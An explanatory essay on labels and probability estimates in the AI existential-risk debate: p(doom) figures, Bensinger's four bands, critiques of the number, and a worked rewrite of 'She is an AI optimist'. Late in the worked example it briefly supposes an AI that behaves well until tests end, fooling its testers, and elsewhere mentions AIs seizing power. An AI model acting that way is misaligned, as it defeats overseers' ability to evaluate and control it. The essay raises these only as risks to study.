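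The label "optimist" can also create false consensus. People in the AI safety community sometimes argue that the danger must be serious because even the optimists put it at 10 percent. That claim fits Rohin Shah, at 10 percent, and Lina Khan, at 15. But LeCun puts the danger at under 0.01 percent and Marc Andreessen puts it at zero, so the claim is true only if the speaker doesn't count them as optimists.

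Suppose that 60 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 1 percent, 30 put it at 10 percent and 10 put it at 50 percent. If the 60 find the subject silly and never discuss it, an audience will hear only from the other 40. The lowest estimate the audience hears will be 10 percent, so "even the optimists say ten percent" will seem true, although most of the researchers said 1 percent.

One collection of opinions from 392 podcast episodes, mainly from shows about AI safety, gave p(doom) estimates ranging from 10 to 99 percent. After readers objected, its compiler conceded that people who doubt the whole idea of p(doom) rarely appear on those shows. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by dismissing everyone above 10 percent as a crank and then concluding that no sensible person is worried.

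### Demonstrated and plausible distortions

Replacing a range of probabilities with two labels hides large differences within each camp. The false consensus is also well documented. People with very different probability estimates and policy positions have signed the same one-sentence statement, and a claim about "the optimists" can change completely depending on who is included.

Strong evidence shows that people underestimate the variety within each political party, and good evidence shows that presenting a country in two colours makes it look more divided. It is less certain how much people exaggerate the distance between the parties' average members, because estimates depend on how researchers ask the question.

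It is plausible, but not established, that "doomer" and "optimist" make people misjudge the AI debate in the same ways, or push them into opposing camps. A fairly simple direct test would be to show two groups of people the same 20 estimates of p(doom), with the labels attached for only one group, and ask both how far apart the estimates were and how much the worried people differed from one another. If the labels matter, the group that saw them should report a wider gap between the estimates and less variety among the worried people.

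Much of the disagreement would remain even if the result were clear. The 2023 forecasters knew one another's estimates and arguments, yet after eight weeks their medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

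## Numbers, probability bands and other replacements for the labels

People who dislike "doomer" and "optimist" have proposed other names, and some would state a probability instead. A replacement has to be more informative than the old labels and short enough that people will use it. Most proposals so far do badly on one of these requirements.

### Bensinger's four bands

Rob Bensinger suggested names for four ranges of p(doom), along with his terms for policy views. AISafety.info lists the four names and their ranges. The examples here use people's public estimates.

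| Name | p(doom) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | Under 2% | Yann LeCun, under 0.01% |
| AGI-wary | About 2–20% | Rohin Shah, 10%; Lina Khan, 15% |
| AGI-alarmed | About 20–80% | Dario Amodei, 25%; Liron Shapira, 50% |
| AGI-grim | Over 80% | Roman Yampolskiy, 99.99% |

The advantage of the bands is that their thresholds are fixed. Khan is AGI-wary whether a listener compares her with superforecasters or with safety researchers. The cutoffs are also sensibly spaced, because the two middle bands are 2.5 and 2.8 wide in log-odds, so moving a person across either takes about the same amount of evidence.

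The outer bands are much looser. Someone who puts the risk at 1.9 percent is a fractionalist like LeCun, but thinks catastrophe is at least 190 times as likely as he does. Evan Hubinger's "more than ten percent" is compatible with three of the four names. The bands are also as ambiguous as p(doom), so the label Paul Christiano gets depends on which of his totals a reader picks. "Wary" and "alarmed" also sound like moods, and a person at 5 percent can be thoroughly alarmed, given what is at stake.

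Few people use the names for these bands, and AISafety.info says that no alternative to "AI doomer" has gained traction. The names probably didn't catch on because a listener has to look up the cutoffs, and anyone who knows a person's band could usually just give the number. "Ten percent" is more precise than "AGI-wary" and just as short.

### Camps based on reasons

Another scheme, from a Facebook post that its author copied to LessWrong, sorts experts into "doomers", "worriers" and "dismissers", mainly by the reasons for their views.

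Doomers in this sense are almost certain of catastrophe, often putting its probability above 95 percent. They usually think that intelligence has a "secret sauce", which an AI either has or lacks. They expect the first AI with it to quickly surpass human abilities, and safety methods that worked on earlier systems to fail. Worriers have many concerns, from the collapse of democracy to AIs that seize power. Dismissers think the risk of extinction should play no part in policy. Some expect dangerous AI to be very far off or safety to be easy, while others think the remedies would be worse than the problem.

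Knowing someone's reasons helps show what might change their mind. A doomer of this kind should become more hopeful if safety methods keep working as AI gets much more capable. But the worriers' estimates range from under 0.1 percent to over 90 percent, and some of them want to press ahead with AGI research while others call that reckless. The author guessed that most people working on AI safety or policy are worriers. If so, the scheme gives the same label to most of the people whose disagreements it is supposed to explain.

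It also counts present-harms critics as dismissers, although they don't dismiss the dangers of AI. Other schemes give these critics their own category. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes a three-sided argument among doomers, boosters and realists. At a Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark said yes. LeCun, a booster, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a realist, said no. They were on the same side of that question but might have disagreed in a debate about regulation.

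Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink* sorts people into four groups: accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and skeptics. The website Doom or Bloom instead places public figures on a map of worldviews, where visitors can add themselves. A map can show that two people have similar views without giving them the same label, but it can't replace a label in a sentence.

### "Pessimist", "concerned" and "skeptic"

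Ruby, who argued against the term "doomer" on LessWrong, preferred to describe a belief in full, as in "people who assign 80+% to Doom". Ruby thought the extra length might help, because it makes talking about people slightly harder without making it harder to talk about arguments. As shorter alternatives, Ruby suggested "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks bad outcomes are quite likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks outcomes could be bad enough to worry about.

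Neither term is an insult, which is an improvement. However, a reader objected that Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are surely pessimists about AI, though both harshly criticize the people Ruby had in mind. "AI concerned" is broader still and, going by Quinnipiac's September poll, would cover most Americans.

Some people call themselves pessimists. One complained on LessWrong that others treat his pessimism as a character flaw rather than a considered forecast. He compared himself to the captain of a high-school football team playing top professionals. The captain should try hard to win and look for unusual tactics, but would be foolish to expect a victory. "Pessimist" suggests to many people that he has stopped trying, a misunderstanding that "doomer" also causes.

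Some LessWrong users prefer "AI risk skeptic" to "AI optimist". The term is more precise because it names what the person doubts, but it becomes ambiguous when shortened to "skeptic". Internet of Bugs uses "skeptics" for people worried about disinformation, faulty facial recognition and other harm that AI is doing now, while some academics use the word for people who doubt that AI will transform society at all. Even the full term is slightly inaccurate for Gebru, who thinks AI is risky and doubts only the talk of extinction. "Extinction skeptic" would be clearer.

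Nevin Freeman looked for a substitute for "doomer" and settled on "AI prepper". One reader thought it an improvement but preferred "strategist", and another was unimpressed. The name is odd for someone who expects no survivors, because preppers prepare to survive a disaster.

### The case for stating a number

A number doesn't depend on a comparison group, and it isn't an insult. "I'm optimistic" can mean a risk of 1 percent or 20 percent, and "the risk is high" is no clearer. One LessWrong reader described safety researchers who are so cheerful that people take them for optimists, although some of them think AI will probably kill them. When asked how big the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. When asked for their p(doom), they usually reveal what they believe, even if they complain about the question first.

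Shapira asks every guest on *Doom Debates* for a number, but he thinks the answer gives only about one *bit* of information, the amount a listener learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The bit is whether the guest's estimate is between 10 and 90 percent. He considers it important because more than a third of his guests either give a figure far outside that range or object to the exercise.

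His estimate of one bit is about right. If a third of guests are outside the range and two-thirds are inside, finding out which group a guest belongs to gives on average

(1/3) × log₂(3) + (2/3) × log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.92 bits

If only one guest in twenty were outside, the question would give about 0.29 bits of information. It is therefore more informative on a podcast with varied guests than at a party of safety researchers, where people apparently ask it most.

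### Different events, and the number as a badge

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people who are trying to reduce AI risk to drop the term. One of his reasons is that people use it for different events, which hides what they disagree about. They may disagree about whether language models can lead to AGI, or about how hard alignment is.

One of his readers gave an example of how this can mislead people. Alice says her p(doom) is 90 percent, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob asks why AIs would kill everyone, and gives 5 percent. He thinks humanity is 95 percent likely to lose control, but considers that acceptable in exchange for AI. They nearly agree about what will happen and disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable, but Alice concludes that their predictions differ.

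Readers can also mistake a shared number for agreement. *taboo p doom* notes that two people can give the same number when one expects AI to use human bodies for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. These outcomes may take quite different measures to prevent.

This objection is easy to answer with a definition. Gowers explained in two bracketed sentences that by "the probability of x-risk" he meant the probability of extinction by AI, and he could then use the phrase freely.

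King's complaint about group membership is harder to answer. He thinks that knowing the term marks a person as part of the subculture that worries about AI, and that many people use a high number to fit in or to start a conversation. He called his post complete speculation, based on a lot of arguing on Twitter, but Scott Alexander has since admitted to something similar. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives a p(doom) of 20 percent and says he may be too attached to it because it sounds neither too high nor too low. His actual estimates are a few points above 20 if there is no pause in AI development and a few points below if there might be one, but he rounds both to 20 because people get angry at numbers like 18.

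Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom people often credit with starting the fashion, has the same complaint. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he compared the number to an astrological sign and doubted that most people have enough practice at forecasting to give a meaningful number. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, refuses to answer when interviewers ask. He thinks the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

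King also predicted that a number would make the warning easier to dismiss. Most people find probabilities strange outside games and the weather, and they find the idea of AI killing everyone strange too, so he expected them to reject both together. He recommended plain language for a general audience, such as saying that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology.

The events of September 2026 were a rough test of this advice. Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, gave no probability, and reached an enormous audience. Critics then attacked Hubinger's number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a probability implies expertise that nobody has. Harford joked that making up a number is easier than keeping every part of the question in mind. King seems to have been right about how critics would respond,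 but it's less clear that the number did harm overall. It also gave reporters a headline, and the two posts appeared too close together for us to separate their effects.

### Whether a number treats the outcome as fixed

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the concept of p(doom) "badly misleading" because people's choices can make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He thinks the concept is good for marketing but bad for understanding. He became frustrated after hearing people at AI companies talk about their p(doom) as if their own decisions had no bearing on it.

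A reader replied that people sensibly ask whether their country will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, even though both depend heavily on what people do. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such a probability is meaningless, but it doesn't address Nielsen's worry about how decision-makers use it.

A 2026 LessWrong post, which calls p(doom) a dumb meme, uses the example of a marriage to show how a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. A husband tells his wife that he sees an 8 percent chance of divorce within five years. She takes this as a sign that he isn't committed and answers 14 percent, which makes him more doubtful, and the forecasts help to end the marriage. Similarly, a head of government who predicts that other countries won't slow down is also signalling that their own country won't.

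Readers objected that almost nobody has that kind of influence. One reader thought that the best and worst choices open to a typical person would change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. The author replied that people also act as members of companies, movements and countries, whose choices together matter a great deal. Both points are reasonable. A private citizen can forecast much as a spectator would, but the head of an AI company can't, because their own choices could affect the outcome.

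Conditional numbers remove most of the problem. If companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary business incentives encourage, Alexander estimates a 50 percent chance that the first AIs powerful enough to eliminate humanity would want to do so. With companies' current efforts, he estimates 20 percent. A company can see from the two figures together that its choices matter, which it could not see from the 20 percent alone.

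The post's remaining objection applies to figures that, like Hinton's, already take other people's views into account. Suppose two people guess how many beans are in a jar. The first writes 1,000. The second, an expert who would have said 5,000, sees this and writes 3,000, which may well be a wise correction. But the average of the written guesses is then 2,000, whereas the average of the independent guesses would have been 3,000.

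The author would rather hear what changed a person's mind. He imagines a man who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, learns of a promising alignment technique, and ends at 9 to 1. The man's p(doom) is still 90 percent, but his odds of extinction have fallen by a factor of 11 (99/9). This means he considers the new evidence eleven times as likely if humanity survives as if it goes extinct. A listener can use that evidence without sharing his gloomy starting point.

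Yudkowsky would also change the question, by asking people for the minimum policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answer would reveal much more than a number about how a person thinks the danger works, but it is much harder to give. Readers asked whose policy he meant and how small the remaining risk had to be. One compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next 50 years. Nobody could have guaranteed that, though people could usefully have discussed what would make peace more likely.

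### "She is an AI optimist", rewritten

A fuller description would name the outcome, the date, the conditions, the credence and the preferred policy. Suppose a journalist has written "She is an AI optimist" about an imaginary researcher. The journalist could instead write:

*She puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 at about 3 percent if companies carry on as they are, and she wants governments to require independent tests of new models but opposes a pause.*

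Now suppose the same article calls a colleague of hers a pessimist because his p(doom) is 30 percent. The two seem to be a factor of ten apart. But when the journalist asks, it turns out that he meant AI permanently taking control from humanity by 2100, whether or not anyone dies. The journalist puts the same questions to both:

| Question | "Optimist" | "Pessimist" |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone by 2050, if companies carry on as they are | 3% | 4% |
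| AI permanently takes control by 2100, if companies carry on as they are | 20% | 30% |
| AI permanently takes control by 2100, if governments require independent tests | 8% | 27% |
| Require independent tests? | Yes | Yes |
| Pause development internationally? | No | Yes |

Most of the two researchers' disagreement about the size of the risk disappears when they answer the same question. Their figures of 3 and 30 percent are 2.6 apart in log-odds, but their estimates are only 0.5 apart on control and closer still on extinction by 2050. They also agree on testing.

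They still disagree about how much testing would reduce the risk. She expects a reduction of 12 percentage points and he expects 3, perhaps because he thinks a dangerous AI would behave well until the tests were over. This largely explains their views on a pause. With testing in place, a pause could remove at most 8 more points by her estimate, but up to 27 by his. They would get further by looking for evidence about whether AI can fool its testers than by arguing over who is an optimist.

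Replacing the labels doesn't always bring people closer to agreement. The concerned and sceptical forecasters of 2023 had already agreed on which outcome to forecast and by what date, but their estimates were still far apart.

### What the longer form costs

The 36-word replacement for "She is an AI optimist" is too long for a headline, but much of it can fit. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes the probability, the outcome, the ten-year limit and the speaker's job in 18 words. It leaves out conditions and policy, so a reader can't tell whether Hubinger thinks anything would reduce the risk, but the article's first paragraph could include them. If only part of the description fits, the outcome and date should stay with the number.

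Someone who mentions AI risk in passing can't recite a table without trying the listener's patience. One reader of the 2026 post asked its author for a short alternative to p(doom), and he admitted he had no catchy replacement. He suggested asking "How worried are you that superintelligent AI could wipe out human civilization?", which invites an explanation but brings back the vagueness of "worried". Another reader gives a number for the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence and adds that other bad outcomes are also likely. That takes a few seconds, and the other person can ask about the rest. People who are unsure can give a range, which takes no longer to say than a single figure and implies less precision.

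In 2023 Bensinger made a chart for recording people's views on many separate questions about AI. A LessWrong writer who collected proposals for replacing the labels thought the chart was too complex to use except in an occasional survey.

Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* after a dispute with someone who had misinterpreted him, so that he could refer people to it. It gives dates, conditions, arguments on both sides and his view of a pause, and it runs to several thousand words. Even so, a reader who wants his credence in an existential catastrophe has to work it out. He gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a 30 percent chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, such as by a dictatorship or a nuclear war:

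20% + 80% × 30% = 44%

Adding the figures this way assumes that AIs that want to eliminate humanity would succeed, which he more or less assumes too. Quoting only his p(doom) of 20 percent leaves out more than half of the total.
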